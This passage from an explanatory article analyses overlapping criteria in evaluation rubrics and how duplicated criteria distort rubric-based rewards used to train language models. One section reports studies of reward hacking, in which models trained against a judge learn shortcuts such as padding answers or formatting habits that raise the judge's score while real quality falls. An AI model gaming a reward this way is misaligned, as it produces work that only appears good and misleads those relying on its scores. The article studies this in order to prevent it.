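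Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with human scores, not correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria, so their results are compatible with a large fall in halo. Separate calls changed the judgements. Luna gave a different answer on 24 percent of them, whereas about 14 percent changed when the researchers repeated whole-rubric calls on a sample of the work. The two main runs were eight days apart, so an update to the model could account for some of the difference.

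Human scores can also show a halo effect. In one of the nine sets, people's scores for correctness correlated at 0.94 with their scores for overall helpfulness. A judge that distinguished the two better than people did could lose accuracy when accuracy is measured by agreement with human scores. On this evidence, an evaluator who needs only a total has little reason to pay for a separate call for each criterion. An evaluator who reports the criterion scores individually has more reason to, and could first judge a small sample with both separate and combined calls, then compare the correlations between criteria and the agreement with people.

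## Measuring overlap: tests applied to one five-criterion rubric

Correlation between criteria is one of several tests for overlap, and these tests can give different results for the same rubric. One example is the rubric for a benchmark of AI research agents. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tried to write five criteria that didn't overlap, then published the correlations between them.

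### The consulting benchmark

Three agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted 70 management consulting tasks, for a total of 210 attempts. In one task, a client can either sign a fixed shipping contract for $9.9 million or pay market rates. The client's files contain a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, but the client's policy requires the current price. At $400, paying market rates would cost $8.19 million and seems cheaper. At a realistic $620, it would cost $9.97 million, so the client should sign the contract.

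A former consultant scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on five criteria:

| Criterion | What an attempt needs for a 3 |
|---|---|
| Data integrity | Every figure and source checks out, and nothing is invented |
| Analytical rigour | The steps are explicit, correct and deep enough for the question |
| Relevance and focus | Every section helps to answer the question |
| Execution precision | All calculations and other operations are correct, including any traps |
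| Format and deliverability | The client could use the document as it stands |

Each task also had about 15 yes-or-no checks, such as whether the final figure was right. To qualify under the benchmark's rules, an attempt must pass at least 80 percent of the checks, average at least 2.5 on the rubric and have no 0 on any criterion. Of the 210 attempts, 29 qualified.

An expert with more than 15 years in consulting cut a longer draft of the rubric to five criteria, partly to remove overlapping judgements. Some overlap remains in the wording. For example, an agent that uses the $400 fuel price has relied on the wrong data, fallen into a trap and made a reasoning error, so one mistake can lower three scores.

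### Pairwise correlation

The simplest test is the correlation between two criteria:

r = Cov(x, y) ÷ (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

| | Data | Rigour | Relevance | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 0.62 | | | |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.58 | | |
| Execution | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | |
| Format | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between pairs of criteria is 0.60. Data integrity and execution precision have the strongest correlation, at 0.74, and data integrity and format the weakest, at 0.45. The criteria form two loose groups. Data integrity, rigour and execution precision assess whether the work is correct, and correlate at 0.69 on average. Relevance and format assess whether it is usable, and correlate at 0.66. The average correlation between the two groups is 0.54. With five equal weights, correctness gets 60 percent of the rubric's total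 weight because three of the criteria assess it.

We can't tell from a correlation alone why two criteria correlate. The agent built on o3 scored 0 seven times on each criterion, and only seven of its attempts had any 0, so those seven must have scored 0 on every criterion. Complete failures like these raise every correlation. Suppose a tenth of attempts score 0 on every criterion, and the scores on the rest are unrelated across criteria, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Every pair of criteria would still correlate at about 0.45.

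The scoring procedure may also have contributed. A second consultant reviewed the scores and treated a low execution score as suspect if the attempt had passed most of the numerical checks. The consultant also compared the data integrity score with the checks on sources and traps. Aligning both scores with related checks could make them more alike.

A correlation can even reverse when a different set of items is compared. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that AI models' scores on a mathematics test and a multi-step reasoning test correlated at about 0.5 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 within a selected group of 188. The paper attributes the reversal to differences in model size.

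### The variance inflation factor

Checking criteria in pairs can miss one that repeats a combination of others. Suppose a rubric has three uncorrelated criteria and a fourth, "overall quality", that always equals their average. The fourth correlates with each of the others at 0.58, slightly below the average for pairs in the consulting rubric, but it adds no information.

The variance inflation factor (VIF), which Eblen and colleagues applied to the NIH scores, catches this:

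VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the criterion's variance that the others predict. The factor is 1 when they predict nothing and infinite when they predict everything, as with "overall quality". The published correlations are enough to calculate it for the consulting rubric:

| Criterion | Variance the other four predict | VIF |
|---|---|---|
| Data integrity | 58% | 2.4 |
| Analytical rigour | 58% | 2.4 |
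| Relevance and focus | 53% | 2.1 |
| Execution precision | 65% | 2.9 |
| Format and deliverability | 51% | 2.0 |

The rubric's criteria all fall below the usual thresholds for the variance inflation factor (VIF), the most common of which is 10 (O'Brien, 2007, *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*). But clarity and readability, which correlate at 0.9 in the essay example, would also fall below 10, with a VIF of only 5.3. Two criteria would have to correlate at about 0.95 to reach 10.

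Researchers designed the variance inflation factor for regression, where a large sample can make up for overlap, as it did in the NIH data. A large sample does not reduce double counting in a total score. Even for regression, *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that no valid logic supports using a threshold to dismiss concerns about overlap. The percentages in the table are more useful to an evaluator because they show that more than half of what each consulting criterion measures can be predicted from the other four, though they don't show which of the four it overlaps with.

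### The effective number of criteria

Another approach is to summarise the whole rubric in one number. The effective number of criteria is the number of uncorrelated criteria that would have as much separate variation as the actual set:

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of its principal components. The matrix for clarity, readability and accuracy has eigenvalues 1.9, 1 and 0.1, so the effective number is 3² ÷ 4.62, or 1.95. This fits the intuition that the essay form has two criteria, one of them listed twice.

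A shortcut avoids calculating the eigenvalues. They always add up to the number of criteria, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. For the consulting rubric this gives 5² ÷ 12.28, or 2.04, so the five criteria vary about as much as two uncorrelated ones would.

A rubric with an effective number of about two may still measure only one quality. If all five criteria measured a single quality, each with enough independent error to bring the correlations down to 0.6, the effective number would be 2.05. Del Giudice (2020) explains in *Effective Dimensionality* that the index describes all the variation in the scores, including noise. Random error therefore raises it, while small samples tend to lower it.

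The result also depends on the formula. Del Giudice considers this version conservative and, for general use, recommends one based on Shannon entropy, which gives larger eigenvalues less influence. The entropy version raises the result for the essay form from 1.95 to 2.16 and for the consulting rubric from 2.04 to about 2.9. Asthana and colleagues suggest that their rubric has two or three underlying factors, but they infer this from the correlations and say the rubric still needs a proper factor analysis.

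AI researchers have begun to use the index, sometimes loosely. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes a nine-criterion rubric as having about one effective dimension, but the largest eigenvalue accounts for 71 percent of the variance, which by this formula implies between 1.7 and 1.9 effective dimensions. Sha and Zhao, more carefully, calculate 1.7 for a leaderboard that averages six test scores, two of which correlate at 0.96, and report a range from 1.49 to 2.20 across different groups of models. They recommend using the number for screening.

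A low effective number doesn't show that any criterion has too much influence. The overlap among the five consulting criteria is fairly even, so if they have equal spreads, each accounts for 19 to 21 percent of the variance in their average.

### Discriminant validity

A correlation of 0.74 might be high or low depending on how accurately the consultants score. If two consultants' data integrity scores for the same attempts correlated at only 0.70, then one consultant's scores for data integrity and execution would correlate more strongly than two consultants' scores for data integrity. It would then be hard to claim that the scores separated the two criteria.

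This comparison tests discriminant validity, a term the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959. Measures have discriminant validity if they distinguish between the things they are meant to measure. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, set out the original criteria, under which measurements of one trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits, even when the different traits are measured by the same method.

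*EviDial* (2026) applies the comparison to judgements of whether nine symptoms of depression can be assessed from a conversation, made under five different protocols. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, and judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.309. The gap is reassuring, but the average correlation for different symptoms combines very different results in Chinese (0.51) and English (0.05). Averaging over all pairs could also hide two symptoms that the protocols don't separate well.

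Rönkkö and Cho propose a more general definition that doesn't require several methods. Two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different things. The usual correction is:

corrected r = r ÷ √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If data integrity and execution precision each had a reliability of 0.9, correcting for measurement error would raise their correlation from 0.74 to 0.82, so the two criteria could still measure somewhat different things. If each had a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation would be 0.99, and the two would be practically the same. The actual reliabilities are unknown because only one consultant scored each attempt. A second consultant checked whether the scores were defensible but didn't rescore the work. Asthana and colleagues plan to have two consultants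 independently grade some attempts for the next release, which would allow the reliabilities to be estimated.

The correction also assumes that errors on the two criteria are independent. When one consultant gives both scores, a halo effect can correlate the errors, and the corrected figure would then overstate how similar the underlying qualities are. Using a different scorer for each criterion would reduce that problem, as it did in the reviews of Australia's writing test.

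### How often one criterion decides the result

Asthana and colleagues also tested their criteria by looking at decisions. In what they call sole-cause analysis, they took the 59 attempts that passed at least 80 percent of the checks and looked for those that scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. There were 12:

| Criterion | Times it was the only one below 2 | Attempts scoring 2 or more on it |
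|---|---|---|
| Execution precision | 5 | 43% |
| Data integrity | 4 | 51% |
| Format and deliverability | 3 | 69% |
| Analytical rigour | 0 | 63% |
| Relevance and focus | 0 | 76% |

The two most strongly correlated criteria accounted for nine of the 12 cases. This is possible because a correlation summarises all 210 attempts, most of them clearly unacceptable, while an acceptance decision can depend on the few where the criteria disagree. Suppose a firm grades 100 reports as pass or fail on data and on calculation. Forty-five pass both, 45 fail both, five fail only on data and five fail only on calculation. The two criteria correlate at 0.8. If the firm requires both, it accepts 45 reports. If it drops either criterion, it accepts 50, including five with a fault it used to catch.

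Duplicate criteria also do less harm when every criterion is a minimum requirement. A report that fails one of two identical criteria also fails the other, so the second doesn't change the decision. If the scores were added together instead, the second criterion would double the penalty.

The analysis doesn't show whether the criteria are distinct, because two error-prone scores for the same quality will sometimes disagree. A criterion that many attempts fail also has more chances to be the only one failed, which partly explains why execution precision comes first. With only 12 cases, a criterion that caused a fifth of such failures overall would have about a 7 percent chance of appearing in none of them.

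A bigger problem is that the count doesn't match the acceptance rule, which sets no minimum of 2. An attempt with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 counts as a sole-cause failure, but raising the 1 to a 3 would bring the average only to 2.2, still short of 2.5. The count therefore doesn't support the claim by Asthana and colleagues that removing execution, data and format from the rubric would have let through all 12 attempts.

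The analysis also misses some decisive scores. Another 13 attempts had at least 2 on every criterion but averaged less than 2.5. An attempt with scores of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 would pass if any 2 became a 3. Relevance or rigour could have decided the result in such cases without appearing in the table. A more direct test would drop each criterion in turn, apply the rule to the remaining four and count how many decisions change.

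### Local independence

The remaining test is for evaluations that treat criteria as evidence of one underlying quality. Rubric Response Theory, a method for training language models, does this explicitly. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, model each criterion like a question in an exam. The chance that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is:

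P(criterion j met) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty, b, is the quality at which an answer has a 50 percent chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, a, controls how steeply that chance rises with quality. If the difficulty is 0, an answer of quality 1 has an 84 percent chance of meeting the criterion when the discrimination is 1, and a 98 percent chance when it is 2. A neural network predicts both parameters from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

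The method then estimates the quality that best explains an answer's whole pattern of passes and failures. It does this by multiplying together the probabilities for the separate criteria and a prior that assumes quality is normally distributed. Multiplying the criteria's probabilities is correct only if the criteria are locally independent (unrelated once quality is held fixed).

Yazdani and colleagues checked this on four collections of rubrics, using 48 answers to each prompt. They measured the dependence between pairs of verdicts as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one verdict reduces uncertainty about the other. The fitted quality explained between 72.8 and 85.3 percent of this dependence, which was small to begin with (average correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12). Answers to a single prompt probably vary less in overall quality than the consulting attempts, some of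 which failed completely.

To find where the rest of the dependence came from, Yazdani and colleagues estimated each answer's quality without the two criteria being tested, then correlated the parts of those two verdicts that the estimate didn't explain. They flagged a pair as redundant if this leftover correlation was unusually high compared with simulated data that satisfied local independence. The leftover correlation is close to the residual halo that Sunkavalli measured in essay judges.

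| Rubrics | Redundant pairs, most similar wording | Expected by chance | Redundant pairs, least similar wording | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 23.5% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Science | 20.2% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| RaR Science | 13.7% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| RubricBench | 16.4% | 10.7% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

The excess is concentrated among criteria with similar wording, as expected if some are near-duplicates. For these pairs, the model counts the same evidence twice. Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common, and that 80 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones meet a certain criterion. An answer that meets it is twice as likely to be good as bad, so the probability that it is good is 67 percent. A paraphrase of the criterion that always gets the same verdict adds no information, but a model that assumes local independence doubles the odds again,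 to four to one, which raises the probability to 80 percent. A third copy raises it to 89 percent.

A more sophisticated model still double-counts near-duplicate criteria. Yazdani and colleagues prove that if a logistic curve replaces the normal one, the method ranks answers by a weighted sum of the criteria they meet, weighting each criterion by its discrimination. A near-duplicate adds its weight to the total as it would in an ordinary composite score. The normal curve can separate answers that the sum would leave tied, but it still multiplies the duplicated evidence.

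Redundancy also makes an evaluation look more precise than it is, much as repeated scores inflate reliability. Under local independence, the information from each criterion adds up, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Counting one criterion twice would therefore appear to cut the error by 29 percent. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which uses a similar model, notes that criteria applied to the same answer may not be independent, a limitation it has not yet tested. Independence is a safer assumption for separate exam questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports average residual correlations close to zero on the AI benchmarks it examined, and on two of them only about 1 percent of question pairs exceeded 0.20.

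Passing the test doesn't prove that a rubric measures one real quality, because what the model identifies as quality can be a judge's general impression, as in the essay audit. The approach also suits only criteria that indicate a shared quality, and the floods and contamination that the town wanted to prevent do not.

### Which test answers which question

| Question | Test | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
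| Do two criteria describe the same requirement? | Additional-signal and remove-one tests | The wording |
| Do their scores move together? | Pairwise correlation | One set of scores |
| Do the other criteria jointly predict this one? | Variance inflation factor | One set of scores |
| How much separate variation does the whole rubric have? | Effective number of criteria | One set of scores |
| How well does one criterion predict the total? | Correlation ratio | Scores and weights |
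| Can assessors tell two criteria apart? | Discriminant validity | Repeated, independent scores |
| Would decisions change without this criterion? | Applying the rule without it | Scores and the decision rule |
| Do two criteria share more than overall quality? | Leftover correlation in a fitted model | Many scored answers |

The wording of data integrity and execution precision suggests a way to reduce their overlap without the missing reliability figures. There is a reason to keep both criteria, since an agent can choose the wrong fuel price without making a multiplication error, or vice versa. But the rubric could assess the choice of figures under data integrity alone, and judge execution precision by whether the calculation is correct given those figures. An agent that used the $400 price would then lose marks for that choice only under data integrity.

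## Generated rubrics as training rewards: removing and reweighting overlap

The consulting rubric had only five criteria, so one person could reread and revise it. AI developers also train language models on rubrics that nobody will read in full, because another model writes a separate rubric for every prompt. One collection for science questions has 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria. At that scale, a program has to find the overlap and correct for it.

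### From rubric to reward

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rubric reward for a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms and asks for the likely diagnosis. The rubric might give high weights to naming the right condition and recognising an emergency, and a low weight to mentioning the usual treatment. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. With weights of 5, 5 and 1, an answer that gives the right condition and treatment but misses the emergency earns 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55.

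Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, compares answers to the same prompt. The model in training writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

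### What training does to a repeated criterion

Suppose a group contains four answers about longer hours. One only explains the benefits and drawbacks, one only makes a recommendation, one does both, and one does neither. The table compares a rubric that lists each requirement once with a rubric that lists the recommendation three times in different words.

| Answer | Reward, each listed once | Advantage | Reward, recommendation listed three times | Advantage |
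|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.26 |
| Explanation only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.63 |
| Recommendation only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.63 |
| Both | 1 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.26 |

With the repeated criterion, training discourages the answer that only explains, which it would otherwise have left alone.

In one-off scoring, this would produce a single bad ranking, but training acts on the ranking repeatedly. In the standard theory, which Zhang and colleagues use, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(reward ÷ β), where a small β lets the model move far from its original behavior. Suppose a word limit leaves room for an explanation or a recommendation but not both, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If the rubric lists each once, they stay equally likely. If it lists the recommendation three times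 and the explanation once, the recommendation earns a reward of 0.75 and the explanation 0.25. With a β of 0.1, the recommendation then becomes about 148 times as likely as the explanation.

The repetition does less damage when answers can easily include both a recommendation and an explanation. Once every answer in a group makes a recommendation, the three criteria add the same amount to every reward and no longer affect the advantages. After that, only the explanation separates the answers, so the repetition has mostly changed what the model learns first. Lasting harm is more likely when requirements compete, or when the model can satisfy the judge without meeting the requirement.

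In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that about 90 percent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Such criteria can overlap without being paraphrases, because a model can do better on many of them at once by adding material. After a model was trained on medical questions with a fairly accurate judge, strong models preferred its answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, which suggests that these requirements compete. The study can't show that the imbalance in the rubrics caused this, since the researchers didn't train a model on a more balanced set.

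Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied how models learn shortcuts that satisfy a judge. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to separate medical questions. The training judge's scores on those questions kept rising, to 72 percent, while the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then fell. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a criterion that never changes is a stable target. For example, a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary will look well organised whatever the content, and each later training step reinforces the habit. If the rubric also has a paraphrase of "well organised", the model is rewarded twice for the same habit.

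### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, address overlap while the rubric is being written. Their method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, was developed at Meta. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first list of criteria. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the method treats it as too broad to tell good answers apart, and the model writes two narrower ones.

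The method then rejects a new criterion if it favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over GPT-4o's, contradicts a criterion already on the list, or substantially overlaps with one. A language model judges overlap by meaning. It should report an overlap if an existing criterion covers at least 70 percent of the new one, or if either is a narrower version of the other. The splitting stops after 15 rejections, on the assumption that the model has no new criteria left to propose. On JudgeBench, a benchmark for AI judges, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

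One of the published examples shows how this can go wrong. A user wants the shortest possible sales email for a service that speeds up websites. The first rubric had seven criteria, one of which limited the email to 100 words. The final rubric has 30, and only one is about brevity. With equal weights, brevity's share falls from 14 percent to 3 percent. A heading in decision analysis loses weight in a similar way when a form splits the other headings into more parts. Two of the 30 criteria reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search results, and two reward tailoring the email to the recipient's niche, so the filter evidently misses some paraphrases. A model that adds a sentence about search rankings gains two points and loses at most one for length.

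### The argument for more criteria and less correlation

Shen and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on how often a rubric prefers the worse of two answers. Each criterion casts a vote of +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. Its edge, μ, is the average of its votes when +1 means the better answer. The bound is:

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw))

The vector w holds the weights and μ holds the edges, so wᵀμ is the weighted sum of the edges. Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which are the parts of their votes that the true preference doesn't explain. Splitting criteria is supposed to increase the numerator, and removing overlap is supposed to keep the denominator small.

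If m criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ, errors with the same standard deviation σ, and the same correlation ρ between any two errors, the bound becomes:

chance of a wrong verdict ≤ exp(−mμ² ÷ (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)))

Suppose each criterion favors the better answer 72 percent of the time, which makes μ about half of σ. If the errors are independent, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 42 percent to 8 percent. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the bound falls only from 73 percent to 69 percent, since adding overlapping criteria usually brings diminishing returns. The bound is very loose, though. For one such criterion it is 88 percent, while the true error rate is 28 percent.

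### What whitening does to duplicates

Finding the weights that minimise the bound requires knowing the edges, and therefore which answers people prefer. Shen and colleagues wanted a method that works without this information, so they use whitened weights:

w = Σ^(−½) × (1, 1, …, 1)

The weight vector is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix times a vector of ones. Applying it is equivalent to transforming the scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then adding them up with equal weights.

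To see what this does to duplicates, take two identical criteria and one independent one, each with a variance of one. The covariance matrix doubles the direction in which the two copies move together and leaves the independent criterion alone. Its inverse square root therefore divides the copies' weights by √2. Each copy gets 0.71 and the independent criterion gets 1, so the pair has 1.41 out of 2.41, or 59 percent of the weight. (Exact copies give a matrix with no inverse, so this is the limit as their correlation approaches 1.)

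Inverse-covariance weights use Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ^(−½). They divide the copies' weights by 2, which leaves the pair with 50 percent, the same as merging the copies. More generally, whitening counts k copies as √k criteria:

| Copies, alongside one independent criterion | Copies' share, equal weights | Whitened weights | Inverse-covariance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% | 50% |
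| 3 | 75% | 63% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Whitening reduces double counting but doesn't remove it. On the essay form, where clarity and readability correlate at 0.9, whitening gives accuracy 41 percent of the weight. Each criterion then accounts for exactly a third of the variance in the total, so writing still accounts for two-thirds because two of the three criteria measure it. Essay Y still wins, since Essay X needs accuracy to have more than 43 percent of the weight. Inverse-covariance weights give accuracy 49 percent, so Essay X wins under them.

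Inverse-covariance weights would minimise the bound if every criterion had the same edge. Whitened weights minimise it if the edges are equal after the transformation. For the two copies, this means assuming that each is 1.41 times as good a guide to quality as the independent criterion. Shen and colleagues prove that whitening has the best worst case when the transformed edges could point in any non-negative direction. Checking whether this condition holds for a real rubric is hard without preference data, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

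### When the shared variation is real quality

A bigger risk is that the method estimates Σ from the scores themselves, because it has no information about which answers are better. In the bound, Σ contains only the criteria's errors, but good criteria correlate partly because they all give better answers higher scores. Whitening doesn't distinguish that agreement from a shared error, so it lowers the weight of both.

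Suppose two criteria measure quality with independent errors and correlate with each other at 0.5. A third, such as whether the answer has an even number of words, is unrelated to quality. With equal weights, the total correlates with quality at 0.71. Whitening shifts weight to the third criterion because it correlates with neither of the others, and the total's correlation with quality falls to 0.67, or to 0.62 with inverse-covariance weights. Deleting the third criterion instead raises it to 0.82. Whitening is therefore safest after a filter has removed the irrelevant criteria, the order Shen and colleagues use.

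The estimate also requires many answers. Scores on eight answers can vary in at most seven independent directions, so a covariance matrix for 20 criteria estimated from them has no inverse unless the analyst adjusts it, for example by adding a small constant to each variance. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge as the number of answers grows, but eight is a small sample.

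Whitening can also produce negative weights. For example, if an "overall quality" criterion correlates at 0.55 with each of three criteria that are uncorrelated with each other, whitening gives those three weights of about 1.53 each and overall quality a weight of −0.70. A model would then lose reward for scoring well on overall quality. The method's scoring formula allows only weights of zero or more, so anyone who applies it has to handle negative weights separately.

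### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Shen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of paired answers. JudgeBench has hard questions on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena. These are the percentages of pairs on which GPT-4o chose the right answer:

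| Rubric | JudgeBench (350 pairs) | PPE (10,200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Recursive decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 |

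(The method of Zhang and colleagues repeatedly takes the two best sample answers under the current rubric and asks a model for criteria that separate them.)

The paper's main gain on JudgeBench is 17.7 points, from 55.6 to 73.3, but whitening accounts for only 3.3 of them. A rubric written with sample answers scored 11.2 points higher than no rubric, and splitting and filtering added another 3.2.

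The choice of sample answers mattered much more than the weights. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3 to 62.3 percent. JudgeBench questions have right answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the stronger model, so its solutions may have reached the judge through the rubric.

The 3.3-point gap is about 12 of the 350 pairs. How likely it is to be luck depends on how often the two sets of weights disagreed. If they disagreed on 60 pairs and whitening was right on 36 of them, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Accuracy with equal weights ranged from 66.3 to 70.0 percent as the researchers changed the number of rejections that stops the process. The limit they used, 15, gave the best result for all three kinds of weights, so the headline figures may be slightly too high. Whitening beat equal weights at all four limits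 they tried, but always on the same questions.

PPE is much better evidence, because whitening gained 2.5 points on its 10,200 pairs, or about 255 pairs, which is too many to be chance. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, whitening gained 3.7 points on JudgeBench and 2.7 on PPE. Whitening seems to help a little, but much less than the headline suggests.

### Importance as well as overlap

In October 2026, Yang, Pan and colleagues compared weighting methods on fixed rubrics, which is a cleaner test because every method had the same criteria and the same verdicts from the judge, and only the weights differed. In their own method, a language model is shown every pair of criteria in both orders and picks the one that matters more for the prompt. If it picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get α times the weight of the other, where α is fixed. Otherwise the two should get equal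 weight. The final weights come from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which reproduces every ratio if they are all consistent with one another. If the answers are too inconsistent, the model repeats the comparisons with access to its earlier reasons.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
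| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Whitening beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, and importance comparisons beat whitening on all six, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Yang, Pan and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which gives their method a small advantage. But on the four benchmarks where they varied α, every value of 2 or more that they tried beat whitening on average.

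They also used the weights to train three small models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for answer length, whitening beat equal weights by 1.4 to 2.7 points, and importance comparisons beat whitening. The results on Arena-Hard were less clear. For one of the three models, whitening won 55.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 56.2 percent for equal weights.

However, importance comparisons don't correct double counting. When two criteria overlap, the language model can rate them equally important, which gives both full weight. Yang, Pan and colleagues prove that equally important criteria get equal weights as long as the comparisons don't contradict one another. Suppose one criterion checks for a recommendation, a second paraphrases the first, and a third checks for an explanation. If all three are equally important, each gets a third of the weight, so the recommendation gets two-thirds.

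Even a clear preference for the explanation may not offset the repetition. Suppose the rubric lists the recommendation three times, the model rates the explanation as more important than each version, and α is 2. Each version of the recommendation then gets 20 percent of the weight and the explanation gets 40 percent, so the recommendation still outweighs the explanation by 60 to 40. The explanation outweighs the recommendation only if α is greater than 3.

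The method may do better than whitening because many criteria in these rubrics are trivial, and giving a friendly closing line the same weight as a correct answer does more harm than including a few paraphrased criteria. An evaluator could address both problems by grouping the paraphrases, comparing the groups, and dividing each group's weight among its members. The comparisons take the most computation, since twenty criteria need 380 model calls per prompt, or 760 if each comparison is repeated, but the resulting weights work for every answer to that prompt.

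### Dropping duplicates together

Yang, Guo and colleagues change which criteria count at each step of training, without reweighting them. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. The same reduced rubric applies to all the answers in a group, so their rewards remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the reward only some of the time. With half the criteria dropped at each step, the 8B model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4 percent on science questions, compared with 50.4 percent without dropout. On medical questions it was 30.1 percent, compared with 28.2 percent.

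Paraphrases weaken the effect of randomly dropping criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, a requirement that appears in r versions disappears completely with probability f^r. With f at 50 percent and three versions, that probability is 12.5 percent, so meeting the requirement still earns some reward on seven out of eight steps on average. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so with the same f the whole requirement disappears half the time.

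A rubric about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children, shows why this is needed. The prompt asks only for the typical age range, but the rubric has 16 criteria. Three of them reward saying that the injury becomes less common after age five, and one of these requires a separate section on it. The program puts all three in the same block, but it puts two criteria about the peak age of two to three in different blocks, so one can be kept when the other is removed.

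Yang, Guo and colleagues compared block dropout with ordinary dropout on two subjects and three sizes of model. Block dropout scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. Most comparisons used one training run per method. For the medium-sized model on medical questions, each method had two runs, and the reported 2.8-point gain comes from the later pair (25.9 against 23.1). In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher (26.2 against 25.1). The two ordinary dropout runs therefore differed by 3.1 points, more than any of the reported gains. It is still encouraging that block dropout scored higher in all six comparisons, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

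They also replayed logged verdicts to measure how much of a dropped criterion's signal is still present in the remaining criteria. For each dropped criterion, they took the strongest correlation with any remaining one, then averaged these correlations. Among criteria on which the answers differed, the average fell from 41 percent with ordinary dropout to 7 percent with blocks. But they built the blocks for this calculation from the verdicts, whereas in training they used similarity of wording, so the 7 percent is what ideal blocks could achieve.

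Neither kind of dropout corrects the weights. Every criterion has the same chance of being kept, so a requirement with three versions still has about three times the influence of a requirement with one, averaged over many steps. With block dropout, that influence is present in some steps and absent in others. A developer who wants the requirement to count once also has to merge the versions or reduce their weights.

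### When repetition is a signal

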